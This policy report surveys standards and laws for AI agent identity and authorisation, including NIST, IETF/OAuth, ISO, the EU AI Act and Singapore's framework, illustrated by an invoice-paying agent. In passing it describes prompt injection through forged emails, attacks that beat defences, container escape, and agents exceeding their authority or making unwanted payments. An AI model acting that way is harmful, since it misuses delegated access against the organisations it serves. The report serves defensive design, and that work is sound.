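CAISI, the NIST centre that ran the hijacking tests, opened its request for information in January 2026 under docket number NIST-2025-0035. The request was meant to gather evidence and did not propose a rule. In *Securing AI Agent Systems*, Wallsten and Oh Lam (2026) review the filings for the Technology Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, and count more than 80 substantive comments. The docket's file numbers run past 530, so these are probably a fraction of the submissions.

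CAISI asked about threats to agents, security practices, ways to assess an agent's security, and ways to limit and monitor the environment where it runs. It also asked about policy, research and collaboration. The request covered attacks such as prompt injection and data poisoning (tampering with the data a model learns from), as well as uncompromised models that do harm by pursuing a badly specified goal.

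The most common position was that NIST should extend its existing frameworks instead of building a new one for agents. Amazon, Microsoft and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) took this view. Trade associations wanted the guidance to stay voluntary and to avoid prescribing particular methods.

Filers also agreed on much of the security advice. Perplexity, Elastic, CrowdStrike and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, all argued for at least one deterministic layer of enforcement outside the model. CSET and the Foundation for American Innovation cited attacks that got past particular defences more than 90 percent of the time when adapted to them. Filers most often recommended least privilege, isolation and supervision while the agent runs. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, wanted each agent in its own virtual machine. Containers are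 a lighter form of isolation, but they share the core of the host's operating system, so a flaw there could let an agent escape.

Anthropic and Microsoft argued that federal definitions of a security incident don't fit cases where an authorised agent causes harm. An agent that pays a duplicate invoice is one example, because nobody broke in and the agent had permission to pay. Staff might not know whether to report the payment, and an organisation that counts only incidents under those definitions would miss it.

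Researchers at Princeton argued that critical infrastructure needs reliability of 99.9 to 99.999 percent, and contrasted this with what today's agents achieve. If that figure means the share of tasks an agent completes correctly, it allows 10 failures in 10,000 tasks at the lower end and one in 100,000 at the higher end. The earlier illustration, in which one call in a thousand was unintended, produced about 490 failures in 10,000 tasks.

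The identity systems around agents also have gaps. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which maintains OpenID Connect, told CAISI that agents need fine-grained answers from access management infrastructure that is still maturing. Partnership on AI, Splunk and CSET made a similar complaint about logging standards. A company could therefore adopt a good access rule but use services that can't apply it or record the result.

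Filers disagreed about whether AI agents are a new kind of technology. According to Wallsten and Oh Lam, the filings treat agents as different in kind from both chatbots and ordinary software because agents combine unpredictable reasoning with delegated authority, memory and speed. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Cybersecurity Better Identity Coalitions Submit Comments to NIST on Agentic AI* reports that one industry group, the Cybersecurity Coalition, instead described agentic AI as an evolution of AI. The disagreement had little practical effect, because even filers who stressed how unusual agents are mostly wanted NIST to extend its existing work.

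That agreement deserves some caution because Wallsten and Oh Lam don't count how many filers held each view, and many of the filers sell agents or products that secure them. Companies that already follow NIST's frameworks may also save money if NIST extends those frameworks instead of replacing them. CAISI's own tests support the technical case for enforcement outside the model, so that case is stronger than the argument from the filers' agreement.

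### The AI Agent Standards Initiative

CAISI launched the initiative while both consultations were open. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* describes three pillars:

1. Support for industry-led standards for agents, and for United States leadership in international standards bodies.
2. Support for open-source protocols that a community of developers builds and maintains.
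3. Research on the security and identity of agents.

CAISI works on these with NIST's Information Technology Laboratory, the National Science Foundation and other agencies. The initiative doesn't set requirements. Its purpose is partly commercial, since NIST wants people to adopt agents with confidence and the United States to dominate the technology. NIST argues that security matters because companies won't connect agents to their systems if they can't trust them, and that agents that can't work with one another would split the market.

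NIST promised research, guidelines and other products "in the months ahead", and said that CAISI would hold listening sessions from April on what prevents particular industries from adopting AI. Since then, the work on authorisation has mainly come from the NCCoE, under the third pillar. It has produced two blog posts, a summary of comments and an online resource hub, which help developers choose among existing standards but are not standards themselves.

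### The NCCoE concept paper

The NCCoE, NIST's cybersecurity centre, builds working examples of secure systems from commercial products and publishes instructions for reproducing them. In the concept paper, Booth and colleagues propose to do this for agents. The commitment is tentative, since they write that the centre is planning a project but also that it will consider starting one based on the comments.

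The project would cover software that takes instructions, gathers more context as it goes, processes the results and may then act. The invoice agent fits this description. Booth and colleagues exclude language models that work only from their training data. They also exclude retrieval-augmented generation, in which software looks up documents and adds them to the prompt before the model answers.

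The project's first phase is also restricted to agents inside an organisation, which can see and control both the agents and the systems they use. This makes the project manageable but postpones a hard part of the problem, which is how to handle agents from untrusted outside sources. For example, if the supplier used its own agent to chase payment, the finance manager's company couldn't issue that agent's credentials or inspect its logs.

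Booth and colleagues list five areas to explore: identification, authorisation, delegation, logging, and tracking where an agent's prompts and data came from. Tracking would allow access decisions to take the source into account. In the forged email example, a decision point could refuse the payment or hold it for review because the new bank details came from an outside message, even if the agent had treated the email as genuine.

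Most of the candidate standards already handle an agent's identity and access: the Model Context Protocol, OAuth, OpenID Connect, SPIFFE and Next Generation Access Control. Booth and colleagues call Next Generation Access Control suitable for agents because it supports delegation, least privilege and policies that change in response to events. The remaining candidate, the System for Cross-domain Identity Management (SCIM), automates creating, updating and removing accounts across many systems. SCIM doesn't authenticate or authorise anyone, but if the company retired the accounts agent, SCIM could remove its accounts from the ledger, the mailbox and the payment service together, so that none was left open by mistake.

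The project would also draw on NIST's guidance on digital identity, protecting tokens, and zero trust, an approach in which a system checks each request instead of trusting everything inside the company network. By August, NIST was also referring to newer specifications that the concept paper doesn't list, including Rich Authorization Requests and AuthZEN's interface for decision points.

Booth and colleagues suggest three situations to test:

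- Agents that help staff with everyday work, such as managing calendars or drafting policy documents, and need delegated access to several sources of data.
- Agents that analyse security information and recommend or take action, where the risk is higher because the data are sensitive.
- Agents that write software and put it into operation, often through automated systems that hold powerful permissions of their own.

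The invoice agent is closest to the first heading, though none of the examples there involves spending money. A demonstration built around calendars could leave out the hardest checks, such as those for a shared spending limit or a payment that times out.

### The question about least privilege

The paper's questions cover the uses of agents, identification, authentication, authorisation, audit and prompt injection. Seven concern authorisation, including one on how to establish least privilege for an agent when nobody can fully predict at deployment which actions it will need.

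Framing the problem around deployment suggests one solution, which Zhou and Zhang propose: deciding on authorisation after deployment. Booth and colleagues ask two related questions that also suggest this approach. They ask whether policies can change as an agent's context changes, and how an agent could prove its authority for a specific action.

They also ask about data that become more sensitive in combination. Suppose a manager may see a department's total pay for each month but not individual salaries. If one person leaves and nothing else changes, an agent can subtract the new total from the old one and tell the manager what that person was paid. Least privilege therefore has to cover what an agent may reveal as well as which records it may open.

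Spruce Systems (2026), the company behind SpruceID, answered the question with a procedure for requesting more access. An agent that needs more than its current permissions allow sends a structured request to a person or another authorised agent. The request must make sense to someone who hasn't followed the task. For example, the accounts agent could ask to read one supplier's ledger entries for ten minutes, naming the task and the manager who assigned it. The company would also attach identity and permissions to the isolated environment in which the agent runs, so that they apply together.

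This procedure would let the company start with a narrow grant and keep a record of each extension. The manager would still have to judge whether each extension is necessary, and frequent requests could produce the consent fatigue that NIST warns about.

Aegis Labs (2026), the group behind the AEGIS specifications, proposed making the agent's purpose part of each decision, which raises the question of who vouches for that purpose. Neither proposal determines the least access an agent needs to carry out an instruction such as "pay whatever we owe". Both move part of that judgement to a point where someone has more information, which is probably the most a general standard can do. The company still has to supply facts about its debts and disputes.

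### What respondents agreed on and disputed

The concept paper received more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the listing for a conference talk on 10 November. The NCCoE has published a summary of the responses on the project's resource hub, and the August blog post also draws on them.

The clearest agreement in the post is that each agent needs its own identity, a view NIST shares with companies that use agents and companies that sell identity systems. Spruce Systems told NIST that every working agent must have a unique identifier in its environment. NIST also found broad recognition that consumers will keep sharing passwords with agents unless the safe method is also easy.

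How to deploy agents remains unsettled. Many people expect cloud services to be safer because these services can confirm an agent's identity with evidence built into the hardware and isolate the agent from other programs. Developers often prefer to run agents on their own computers, despite the risks that NIST describes. Many respondents and other specialists regard human approval as fundamental, but NIST cautions against relying on it too heavily.

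The main dispute is over whether today's identity standards can serve as the foundation. Aegis Labs says they cannot. A reader from Hushmesh, a company with its own design for digital identity, raised a different objection in a comment on the August post. The reader argued that an organisation that accepts another organisation's agent must also trust that organisation's administrators, servers and handling of keys, and that when agents from several organisations work together, each one adds weaknesses that a valid token does not reveal.

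The Hushmesh objection is stronger for agents that cross company boundaries than for the invoice agent, which runs on the company's own server under its own administrators. It suggests that a successful demonstration inside one organisation would be little evidence that existing standards work between several, but it doesn't show that they fail in the setting NIST chose to study first. Both objectors also promote their own alternatives.

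### Ten tenets and a project still to come

On 27 October, Booth (2026) set out ten principles in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, written with Fisher, Galluzzo and Tom Clancy of MITRE. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* reports that the responses to the concept paper directly shaped the principles.

Under the tenets, each agent has its own identity, which investigators can trace to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and easy to withdraw. People should become involved as the stakes rise. The system should keep what an agent may do separate from what it decides to try, and record the agent's actions in a log that the agent can't alter. NIST holds that "guardrails alone are insufficient", which is consistent with most of the evidence from the hijacking tests.

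The tenets depend on one another. For example, stopping a confused deputy requires all four of controlled delegation, least privilege, a policy outside the agent and deterministic access decisions. Organisations are to apply the tenets according to the risk of the agent's transactions, its surroundings and the tools it can use.

As Biometric Update describes them, the tenets set a goal of minimal access but give no method for working out the minimum. NIST acknowledges that today's standards and products don't fully meet every tenet, and the NCCoE project is meant to close that gap. Unlike the concept paper, the tenets cover consumer agents as well as those inside companies, and NIST now plans demonstrations in both settings.

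The centre hasn't reported any results from those demonstrations. In November, NCCoE's project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, gave the status as "Soliciting Comments", and Galluzzo's listing for the same month still described the project as planned. The centre now accepts comments with no deadline. Its final product will be a practice guide in the SP 1800 series, with example designs, instructions for building them and lessons from the laboratory. Until then, the tenets are an informed statement of what NIST wants, and no NCCoE system has been shown to meet them.

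### What a control overlay would add

The control overlays would be more specific than the tenets. NIST Special Publication 800-53 is a catalogue of security and privacy controls. NIST defines three starting sets of these controls, called baselines, for systems where a failure would have a low, moderate or high impact. An overlay adjusts a baseline for one kind of system. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* describes an overlay as a fully specified set of controls, enhancements and supporting guidance.

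For example, the catalogue's control for non-repudiation, AU-10, is only in the high-impact baseline, so an agency that runs a payment agent on a moderate-impact system wouldn't have to apply it under the baseline alone. An overlay for agents could add the control, specify which actions need proof and explain what counts as proof when software acts for a person.

NIST hasn't decided which controls the agent overlays will contain. These nine from the catalogue's fifth revision bear most directly on the invoice agent:

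| Control | General requirement | Use for the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| AC-3, access enforcement | Enforce approved permissions | Block any payment that the rule forbids |
| AC-5, separation of duties | Divide duties that are risky in combination | Don't let one agent add a supplier and also pay it |
| AC-6, least privilege | Allow only the access that assigned tasks need | Limit payees and amounts |
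| AC-24, access control decisions | Apply decisions to each request before enforcement | Check every payment, not just the login |
| IA-4, identifier management | Assign and manage unique identifiers | Give the accounts agent its own name |
| IA-9, service identification and authentication | Verify services before they communicate | Have the payment service verify the agent |
| AU-3, content of audit records | Record what happened, when, where and who was involved | Link the payment to the agent and the manager |
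| AU-9, protection of audit information | Prevent unauthorised changes to logs | Keep the log out of the agent's reach |
| AU-10, non-repudiation | Keep strong evidence of who performed an action | Prove who approved a particular payment |

None of these controls depends on predicting the agent's behaviour, which supports the filers who wanted NIST to extend its existing catalogue. But AC-6 assumes that someone can say what the assigned task needs. A useful overlay would have to explain how to determine those needs when the instruction is open-ended, or at least when to replace a standing permission with a decision on each call.

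The project has five proposed overlays, which cover generative AI assistants, predictive AI, single agents, systems of several agents, and AI developers. A separate overlay for systems of several agents makes sense because delegation and combined permissions create risks that reviewing each agent's permissions separately would miss.

On 2 December 2026, the only overlay available for download from NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* was an annotated outline for predictive AI, not a full public draft. NIST had released it on 8 January for discussion at a workshop and asked for early comments by 13 February. Predictive AI estimates or classifies things, such as whether a payment looks fraudulent, and doesn't normally choose and carry out a series of actions, so the outline isn't a substitute for either agent overlay.

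Even when NIST finishes the overlays, they may not cover some unwanted actions by agents, such as duplicate payments. Their stated purpose is to protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information and users, the traditional aims of computer security. A duplicate payment doesn't leak data from the ledger or take the payment service offline, and the ledger may record it accurately. An overlay could cover duplicate payments by treating an unwanted transaction as a failure of integrity, but NIST would need to make that explicit.

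### From "AI" to "Super Intelligence"

The overlay project was originally called Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems, or COSAiS. NIST renamed it on 20 October under the executive order of 29 September, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence*. According to NIST's notice, federal departments and agencies must use "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI". Earlier documents keep their original wording, so the NCCoE's "SI agent" project is still based on a concept paper about "AI agents".

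The new federal term "SI agent" doesn't imply a more capable system. It can refer to an ordinary program that reads invoices, although researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for something far beyond human ability. The notice mentions no change to the controls or to who must follow them. A search for federal guidance may require both names.

### Which documents bind anyone

The concept paper, the tenets and the overlay outline impose no duties. Booth and colleagues tell readers to carry out their own risk assessment before adopting any measure. Two United States agencies contributed to the six-agency guidance, which is also voluntary.

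SP 800-53 carries more weight within the government. FIPS 200, a mandatory Federal Information Processing Standard issued by the Secretary of Commerce, requires agencies to select controls from it. The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) also directs agencies, in Circular A-130, to apply NIST's guidelines. The Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 (FISMA) makes agency heads responsible for protecting their information systems. Separate rules govern national security systems.

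A civilian agency that deploys a payment agent must therefore already protect it with controls from the catalogue. Without an agent overlay, its security staff decide for themselves how least privilege applies to software that picks its own steps, and two agencies could reach very different answers. Agencies can also adjust controls to their own systems, so publishing an overlay wouldn't automatically make every control in it compulsory.

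Several decisions could make the overlay mandatory. An agency could include it in the security plan that a system must satisfy before use. OMB could instruct all agencies to apply it, or the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency could require it of civilian agencies through a binding directive. The government could also write it into contracts. FedRAMP, the federal programme that assesses cloud services for government use, has long based its requirements on SP 800-53, so a company selling an agent to federal agencies might have to meet the overlay to keep them as customers.

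Wallsten and Oh Lam argue that a published NIST standard is likely to become a benchmark for reasonable care in negligence cases, a condition in federal purchasing and a test that insurers apply. This is a forecast about agent standards rather than evidence from cases. It is more plausible for an overlay with specific controls than for ten general tenets, because a court or an insurer can check whether a company gave its agent a separate identity much more easily than it can decide whether the agent's access was "minimal".

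Wallsten and Oh Lam also worry about competition. Several companies want NIST to adopt their own approach to agent identity, and whichever design it chose would become the default for everyone else. Small developers could struggle if that design assumed the resources of a large cloud provider. Only one filer, the developers' association ACT, raised this danger directly. Wallsten and Oh Lam don't think any one company can currently dictate the result, because the filers work on many different parts of the technology. The issue is best raised before an overlay enters contracts, because suppliers will have built their products around it by then.

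## What international standards bodies and other governments have done

Engineers who write internet protocols have produced the most detailed rules on how an agent should prove its identity and authority, but companies don't have to follow those rules. The laws that do bind companies are European and were passed before agents were common, so each company has to work out how they apply to an agent. Singapore has written a voluntary framework specifically for agents.

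### How a draft gains standing at the IETF

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) publishes OAuth and many of the other standards that agents rely on. If a working group adopts an individual Internet-Draft, the group takes over the text and may rewrite it. The Internet Engineering Steering Group (IESG) must then approve the result before the IETF publishes it as an RFC.

IETF working groups are receiving more drafts about AI agents than they can read. At an OAuth working group meeting on 1 June 2026, George Fletcher presented 32 drafts on agents and delegation from the previous six months, which he had found and sorted using Anthropic's Claude. According to the IETF's *Minutes interim-2026-oauth-03* (2026), seven of them dealt with the mechanics of delegation, and several unrelated authors were using the same abbreviation, AIP. Co-chair Rifaat Shekh-Yusef gave priority to documents the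 group had already adopted, and wanted any new proposal to have people who intended to deploy it.

An IETF draft's file name usually shows whether a working group has adopted it, since the names of adopted drafts begin with "draft-ietf" and the group's name. *Transaction Tokens For Agents* is easy to mistake for an OAuth group draft because its file name starts with "draft-oauth", but it is an individual proposal that the group hasn't adopted.

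### The agent draft that WIMSE adopted

The IETF's broadest adopted text on agents is *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo et al., 2026), a draft in the WIMSE group, which works on identity for running programs. It describes how to combine existing standards for agents instead of inventing a new protocol. Its six authors work for Defakto Security, AWS, Zscaler, Ping Identity, OpenAI and Okta. In July they asked WIMSE to adopt the draft, and by 9 September the group had adopted and renamed it. Kasselman is also one of WIMSE's chairs, though his fellow chair Justin Richer announced the call for adoption.

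Adoption means that the group has agreed to work on the text, not that it accepts every rule. In the July version, the last before adoption, the main rules for the invoice agent would be these:

- The agent has exactly one identifier, which stays the same for the life of that identity, and credentials that expire. A fixed API key doesn't count as an identity.
- The language model has no access to the agent's credentials, so injected text can't trick it into revealing them.
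- The payment service uses both the agent's identity and the manager's when it decides whether to allow access.
- A click on "approve" in the agent's own window isn't authorisation. The authorisation server has to turn the manager's answer into a grant that the payment service can verify.
- A service that learns of a withdrawal stops relying on the old tokens and on any decisions it has stored.

A revoked token can keep working until it expires, which the rule on withdrawal could prevent. But the warning reaches only services that subscribe to such notices, and Kasselman and colleagues make subscription optional.

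The draft also leaves to others the hardest part of authorisation, which is translating the agent's assignment, or "mission", into specific access requests before the agent asks for a token. The contents of the access policy and the criteria for compliance are also outside its scope. For example, a mission might be "Pay whatever we owe this supplier". A payment service that followed the draft could identify the calling agent and whom it was acting for, but would be no better able to detect that invoice 2057 was a duplicate.

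The draft's minimum audit record has a similar gap, as it leaves out the user's original instruction. It includes the agent, the user, the action, the decision and any later withdrawal, in a log that reveals tampering.

The July proposal met some resistance. According to the IETF's notes of the WIMSE meeting, one participant opposed adoption because the text confused definitions, and another wanted to separate agents from workloads, the group's term for running programs. A third doubted that every agent is a workload, citing a program that has only a client name and a secret. The distinction matters because the platform on a company server can confirm which program is running before it issues a credential, but an agent that an employee starts on a laptop may have no comparable check. The draft's identity rules are therefore hardest to apply to the local agents that worry NIST.

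### Authority that crosses organisations

Suppose the accounts agent needs a list of open invoices from the supplier's billing system. The supplier runs its own authorisation server, which has no information about the finance manager. *OAuth Identity and Authorization Chaining Across Domains*, an OAuth group document, sets out three steps for handling the request.

1. The agent exchanges its token at its own company's authorisation server for a short-lived signed grant addressed to the supplier's server.
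2. It presents the grant to the supplier's server, which checks that the company's server issued it.
3. The supplier's server issues its own access token, and the agent uses that token to query the billing system.

According to *OAuth Identity Chaining, Transaction Tokens & HITL* (DeCock, 2026), the IESG approved the specification in summer 2026, putting it on course to become a Proposed Standard. DeCock works for Duende, which sells identity software. The supplier now learns who originally authorised the request and what that person was allowed to do. NIST left this setting out of the first phase of its agent project, so the IETF is further ahead on it. The supplier still has to trust the company's authorisation server, because a false grant from that server would look the same as a true one.

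Under a newer proposal, an individual draft called the OAuth Transaction Authorization Challenge, a payment service can refuse a payment until someone has approved it. The service returns a signed description of the payment, which the agent passes on and can't alter without detection. The authorisation server then finds the right approver, such as a manager or the compliance department. If the approver agrees, the server issues a token that is valid only for the payment described. DeCock points out that in many current systems the agent asks the user for approval locally, and the payment service can't verify the answer.

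This would fill a gap that Kasselman and colleagues acknowledge. They recommend an existing OpenID protocol for requesting approval on the manager's phone, but only the agent's application can start it, so it doesn't suit approvals that become necessary mid-task. The challenge lets the payment service start the process, though it wouldn't reduce consent fatigue.

Other individual drafts are narrower in scope. *Transaction Tokens For Agents* (Raut, 2026) adds the agent's name to the token that accompanies a request through a company's internal systems. *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) combines several OAuth extensions for agents that act for users. *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kuehlewind and Birkholz, 2026) proposes audit records that link the user's intent to the delegation and the resulting action. Such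 records would supply the evidence missing from the WIMSE draft's minimum record.

Dick Hardt, who edited the OAuth 2.0 standard, doubts that OAuth is the right foundation for agents. His alternative, the AAuth protocol, is another individual draft, which expires on 17 December (Hardt, 2026). He told the June meeting that AAuth had three deployments and four more on the way. At the same meeting, Kasselman distinguished quick repairs to companies' existing OAuth systems from replacing the infrastructure, which could take nearly a decade. Both men could be right on that timescale. Three deployments are too few to show that a new protocol works better, and a company deploying an agent this year has little choice but to use OAuth.

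A proposed charter for the OAuth group would add the authorisation of automated agents to the group's work, including agents that act across several organisations (the IETF's *Web Authorization Protocol (oauth)* (2026)). Comments on the proposal closed on 31 May. Fletcher warned that a wider charter would achieve little if the same three people ended up doing all the work.

| Text | What it would do | Standing |
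|---|---|---|
| Identity and Authorization Chaining | Carry a user's authority into another organisation | OAuth group document, approved by the IESG |
| Transaction Tokens | Carry a request's details through internal systems | OAuth group document; proposed charter aims to send it to the IESG in December 2026 |
| Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant | Let a company's identity provider vouch for an employee | OAuth group document |
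| Agent draft by Kasselman and colleagues | Combine existing standards for agents | Adopted by WIMSE |
| Transaction Authorization Challenge | Let a service demand approval of one operation | Individual draft |
| Drafts by Raut, by Liu and colleagues, and by Kuehlewind and Birkholz | Name agents in tokens, combine extensions, audit delegation | Individual drafts |
| AAuth by Hardt | Provide an alternative to OAuth | Individual draft |

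### An unanswered question about ownership

The IETF has also considered forming a separate working group on communication between agents. In non-binding shows of hands at a meeting in Vienna on 23 July 2026, attendees favoured forming the group by 154 to 51 but rejected its proposed initial scope by 124 to 38, according to the IETF's *Minutes — Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto) BoF* (2026). Suresh Krishnan, one of the proponents, said he expected OAuth to handle what an agent is authorised to do.

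Two participants asked who would be responsible for an agent. Thomas Hardjono asked whether the framework would record ownership so that lawyers could assign liability, and said the American Bar Association was interested. Naveed Ihsanullah pointed out that sessions end and credentials expire, so a later audit needs to identify a lasting owner. He asked whether the group would treat ownership as a missing building block or assume someone else had covered it. The IETF's minutes record no answer to either question.

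Ihsanullah's point applies to the invoice agent too. Its five-minute token names the finance manager, but by the time an auditor finds the duplicate payment, the manager may have left the company and someone else may be running the agent. The token records only who delegated the authority that day, so the company still has to keep its own register of who is responsible for the agent.

### The OpenID Foundation, W3C and FIDO Alliance

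In October 2025, the OpenID Foundation published *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a white paper by its community group on AI and identity. The group argues that agents acting autonomously need their own credentials, permissions and audit trails. According to The Paypers' *OpenID Foundation warns of security flaws in AI agent identity*, the paper recommends established protocols such as OAuth 2.0, with the Model Context Protocol connecting agents to tools. It also recommends that companies manage agents from creation to retirement, much as they manage employees' accounts.

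The foundation has since continued to build on existing standards. Besides publishing AuthZEN's interface, it has worked on withdrawing access faster through the Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP), which lets services notify one another when, for example, an administrator has ended a session. If the manager's company withdrew the agent's access at 09:01, a payment service using CAEP could act on the notice at once instead of waiting for the token to expire. The main specification leaves many technical choices open, so two products that follow it may not work together. DeCock reports that a stricter profile was in public review until 25 September 2026, with a vote of members to follow.

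The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) Credentials Community Group discussed MCPI, a proposal for agent identity, on 7 April 2026. Participants agreed to put the proposers in touch with the working group on verifiable credentials, which are digital statements that a recipient can check cryptographically (W3C's *[MINUTES] CCG Atlantic 2026-04-07* (2026)). Anyone can join a W3C community group, and its discussions don't make a proposal a W3C standard.

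The FIDO Alliance's specifications underlie passkeys, which let people log in with a cryptographic key on their device instead of a password. Kasselman and colleagues recommend a passkey or a similar method when a user approves an agent's access. A passkey is good evidence that the user approved the access, since a fake website can't capture and reuse it. It doesn't identify the agent or limit what the agent does next.

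### Management and security standards

ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) develop standards for information technology through a joint committee, JTC 1. Its subcommittee SC 42 covers AI and SC 27 covers security. SC 42's vocabulary standard, ISO/IEC 22989:2022, defines an AI agent as an automated entity that senses its environment and acts on it to achieve its goals. That definition covers much more than software built around a language model, so a standard that uses the term isn't necessarily about such software.

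ISO/IEC 42001:2023 sets requirements for an AI management system, the policies and procedures by which an organisation governs its use of AI. Organisations can be certified against it. The controls in Annex A cover matters such as roles and responsibilities (A.3.2), event logs (A.6.2.8), intended use (A.9.4) and the division of responsibilities with suppliers (A.10.2), but none is devoted to access.

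An organisation has to turn to SC 27's security standard, ISO/IEC 27001:2022, for access controls. Its Annex A covers access control (5.15), identity management (5.16), access rights (5.18) and privileged access (8.2). The accompanying guidance in ISO/IEC 27002 extends identity management to non-human users, which need separate approval and independent oversight. A certificate for ISO/IEC 42001 alone gives little assurance about an agent's permissions, because the company could document the invoice agent's purpose thoroughly and still let it pay 10,000 dollars to anyone.

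The European standards body ETSI comes closer to an access rule for agents in EN 304 223, its baseline security requirements for AI. The design principles in clause 5.1.2 require developers and operators to grant an AI system only the permissions on other systems that its function needs, and to assess the risk of those permissions. The invoice agent's 10,000-dollar ceiling would be hard to justify under this rule. Operators must also log the actions of the system and its users. The standard is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it.

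### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, applies its main technical duties to high-risk systems. These include AI used in certain regulated products or for purposes listed in Annex III, such as selecting job applicants or assessing people's creditworthiness. An agent that filters job applications would normally be high-risk. The invoice agent probably isn't, since paying a supplier's bills isn't on the list. A company could therefore give it far too much access without breaching these duties.

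The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026 for Annex III uses. An amending regulation, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for those uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

Three articles affect an agent's access. Article 12 requires a high-risk system to record events automatically, so that people can identify risks and monitor its operation. A useful log for the recruitment agent would show which files the agent opened and which applicants it rejected, but the article doesn't require the log to identify the permission or policy that allowed each action.

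Article 14 requires systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively, disregard or reverse their output, and stop them safely. Oversight measures must suit the system's risk and autonomy, which is a reason to give a more independent agent narrower authority. The designer would also need a way to withdraw any authority the agent has passed on.

Article 15 requires protection against unauthorised third parties who exploit weaknesses to change how a system behaves. Prompt injection fits this description. An access check outside the model would be a sensible way to limit the harm, but the article lets the provider choose the method. The requirement is less useful against an agent that exceeds its authority with no outsider involved.

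Providers can demonstrate compliance with the Act through harmonised standards, which the European bodies CEN and CENELEC develop in a joint committee, JTC 21. The committee's projects cover logging, human oversight and cybersecurity. Under Article 40, once the EU has published a reference to a harmonised standard, a system that conforms to that standard is presumed to meet the duties it covers. A clause on agents' permissions in one of these standards would therefore have more legal effect than the same clause in an ordinary voluntary standard.

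The NIS2 Directive (2022/2555) may affect more payment agents because it applies to organisations based on their sector and size, regardless of what software they use. It covers sectors such as energy, health, banking and cloud services. Article 21 requires organisations to manage security risks with proportionate measures, including access control policies and, where appropriate, multi-factor or continuous authentication. If the finance manager's company runs a hospital, its access policy has to cover any software that can read its mailboxes and ledgers, including an agent.

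Implementing Regulation 2024/2690 details the duty for some digital businesses, including cloud providers and online marketplaces. They must assign access rights according to least privilege and separation of duties, and set up unique identities for their systems as well as their users. An agent that shared the manager's login would be hard to reconcile with the requirement for unique identities.

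### Singapore's framework

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority released its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026. The framework advises organisations to give each agent its own identity and to tie that identity to a supervising agent, a person or a department. It also advises them to record whether the agent is acting independently or for a particular user. This comes close to the lasting owner that Ihsanullah asked for.

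The framework recommends giving an agent only the access to tools and data that its task requires, and generally no more authority than the person who delegated the work to it. The limit on authority would have stopped the insider in the six agencies' firewall example. It wouldn't restrain the invoice agent if the finance manager is allowed to pay any supplier 10,000 dollars, because the agent would have no more authority than she does.

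The framework also advises organisations to set checkpoints where a person must approve an action, especially one that is risky or hard to reverse, such as a payment. People and organisations remain accountable for what their agents do.

### Identity, checks and responsibility compared

| Text | Does the agent need its own identity? | Must someone check access at each action? | Who answers for an unauthorised action? |
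|---|---|---|---|
| WIMSE agent draft, July version | Yes, exactly one identifier | The service must use the agent's and user's identities in access decisions; the policy is left open | Requires traceable records; silent on liability |
| EU AI Act, Articles 12, 14 and 15 | Silent | Silent; requires logs and the ability to intervene | Providers and deployers have duties, but these articles don't assign liability for a single action |
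| NIS2, Article 21 | Silent; the implementing regulation requires unique identities for systems at some digital businesses | Requires access control policies; silent on each action | The organisation; under Article 20, its managers can be liable for breaches of Article 21 |
| Singapore's framework | Yes, linked to a person, department or supervising agent | Recommends minimum access, with human approval at checkpoints | The organisation and the people it makes responsible |

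The texts written for agents agree most on identity. The international texts are less strict about checks at each action than the six-agency guidance, which recommends a central decision on every request. A company could satisfy Article 21 of NIS2 with a sound access policy that it applies only when the agent starts. None of the four texts explains how to write the rule for a fresh check.

None of them makes the agent responsible, but they leave open how people and companies divide the loss. If the invoice agent pays 1,400 dollars to a thief, the company that deployed it loses the money, but it might blame the developer for a weak defence against injection or the manager for approving the payment. In Europe, contracts and national liability law would mostly decide that dispute, because the European Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive in 2025. The company's best protection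 is therefore likely to be a contract that states who bears the loss when an agent acts within its permissions but against its instructions.
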